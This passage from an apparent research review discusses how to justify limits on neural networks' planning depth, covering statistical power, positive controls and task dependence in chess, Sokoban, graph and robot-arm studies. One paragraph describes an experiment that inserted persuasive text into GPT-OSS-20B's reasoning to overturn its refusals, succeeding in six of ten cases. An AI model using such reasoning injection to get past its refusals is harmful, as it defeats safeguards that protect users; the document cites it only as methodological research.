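A negligible average effect doesn't show that a network looks no further than a given depth, because the planning horizon is the furthest it looks in any puzzle. If a distant ply lowered the log odds by 2 in one puzzle out of 50 and had no effect in the others, the average would be only 0.04. A better approach is to test each puzzle separately and count the positive results. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% with no positives in 50 puzzles, or 0.15% with none in 2,000.

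*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes how a count of zero can mislead. One experiment tried to reverse GPT-OSS-20B's refusals by inserting text into its reasoning that argued the refused request was acceptable. None of seven refusals changed, so the model's decisions looked irreversible. But by a common rule of thumb, zero out of seven is compatible with a true reversal rate as high as about 43% (an exact calculation gives 35%). A later experiment with stronger text reversed six of ten refusals.

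### Checking the methods on known horizons

A larger sample does not fix a test designed to detect the wrong thing. Bush and colleagues would have missed most of the Sokoban plan with their whole-layer probes, however many levels they used. The best check would be to train networks with known planning horizons, such as two, four and eight steps, and see whether probes and patching recover those numbers. No published study seems to have done this.

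*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) comes closest to such a test. Small transformers received a sequence of random numbers. At some positions, the correct output was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and at the others it was the current number. A network does best if it computes sin(10x) as soon as x arrives, before it needs the result. Linear probes found this value in the activations. They could not have computed it from x, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

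The researchers also trained "myopic" networks, which got no training signal for computing anything useful only at later positions. When every output was a sum, these networks did no better than always answering zero. The experiment shows that probes can detect preparation when a task requires it. But it does not test a series of increasing horizons, and the stored value helps with a later output without affecting the present one.

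*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what the network computes. The paper's examples include sorting and checking brackets, but no planning. One could write a program that follows exactly four edges and test whether patching finds all four. However, compiled networks may be much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them could still fail on Leela.

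In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted box pushes less far ahead in a smaller DRC, with one layer and one pass per action, than in the usual one. That difference is plausible, but they did not independently measure either network's horizon. The networks that Ye and colleagues trained would be better test cases, because theory and behaviour both indicate limits of nine and 27 edges.

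To be 95% confident that a test detects planning to a given depth at least 95% of the time, a researcher would need to try it on 59 networks that plan to that depth, and the test would have to detect the planning in every one.

Until such networks exist, researchers can include a positive control, something they know the network represents. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure whether certain directions in a model's activations belonged to a set related to morality. At the last token before the model's reply, directions known to belong scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that some random directions reached, so a low score there could not show that a direction was outside the set. In a chess study, a probe that fails at the ninth ply should at least succeed at the third on the same puzzles, though success at the third would not prove that it could detect the ninth.

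### When an engineer sets the number of steps

Some systems plan explicitly, and an engineer chooses how many steps ahead they predict. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) shows that even this number is not the planning horizon. The paper studies a simulated robot arm with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. A separate planner uses the model to predict K steps for each candidate sequence of actions, and ranks the sequences by how close their predicted states come to a target.

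To measure how far ahead this helps, they took moments from an expert's demonstrations and used what the expert saw L steps later as the target. They then ranked the expert's next actions against 100 random action sequences. They counted the ranking as reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

With K = 5, the ranking was reliable for targets up to five to ten control steps (of two actions each) away, depending on which pretrained vision network the model used. The range can exceed five steps because imagined states can move towards a target without reaching it. The expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks.

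This range was not a fixed property of the world model. For targets 20 steps away, 33% of random sequences scored better than the expert's at K = 5, 16% at K = 10 and none at K = 20. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range at K = 5. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the world model, the robot's success rate fell from 92% to 41% when the target was 20 steps away instead of five. The problem is the scoring, because a good action sometimes leads away from the target at first, such as when the gripper must get into position before grasping. In a drawer-closing task, about 75% of random sequences scored better than the expert's at K = 5, but none did at K = 20.

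Alrasheed and colleagues discovered this because they could change K. Researchers who study Leela or a language model have no such setting, so they may mistake a limit of their method for a limit of the network. They also choose how far ahead to test. Nainani and colleagues point out that early probes for future tokens used a distance fixed in advance. A signal at the furthest distance tested, such as Cruz's weak one at the seventh ply, gives at most a lower bound on how far the network looks.

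### From one task to another

A limit on look-ahead depth that holds for one set of inputs may be too low for another. Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead depends on the type of puzzle and on whether the line ends in checkmate.

Ye and colleagues give a more extreme example. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs, and the networks were almost perfect on new ones. But they almost always made a mistake on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, where connected nodes were at most nine edges apart. The networks had learned to guess from the number of edges at each node. Other networks with the same architecture, trained only on graphs with distances of up to nine, could handle the chains. Someone who tested only the first networks on the chains would have greatly underestimated the architecture's limit.

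A language model's measured depth limit can also change with its prompt or training. In the star-graph tests by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, adding examples to the prompt raised the depth GPT-5.4 could solve, and some models trained on shallower puzzles first reached depths they could not learn directly. Before applying a measured limit to a new task or prompt, a researcher would have to show that the same component causes the limit in both cases and that the network has no other way to reach the answer.

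An upper bound can still be justified if it is limited to a specific network, set of inputs, definition of a step and amount of computation. If the bound rests on a proof, the network must meet the proof's assumptions about weights, width and precision. If it rests on experiments, the test must have detected look-ahead of the relevant depth in other networks, cover depths beyond the proposed limit and have enough data to rule out effects large enough to matter. A bound on what the network *could* do also requires serious attempts to make it look further ahead, with better prompts, further training or more thinking steps.

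For example, suppose a test detects 95% of the cases in which Leela looks more than nine plies ahead, and it finds none in 2,000 positions drawn at random from Leela's games. We could then say with 95% confidence that Leela looks further than nine plies in fewer than about 0.16% of positions from such games. The result would not cover composed chess problems, or Leela after further training.
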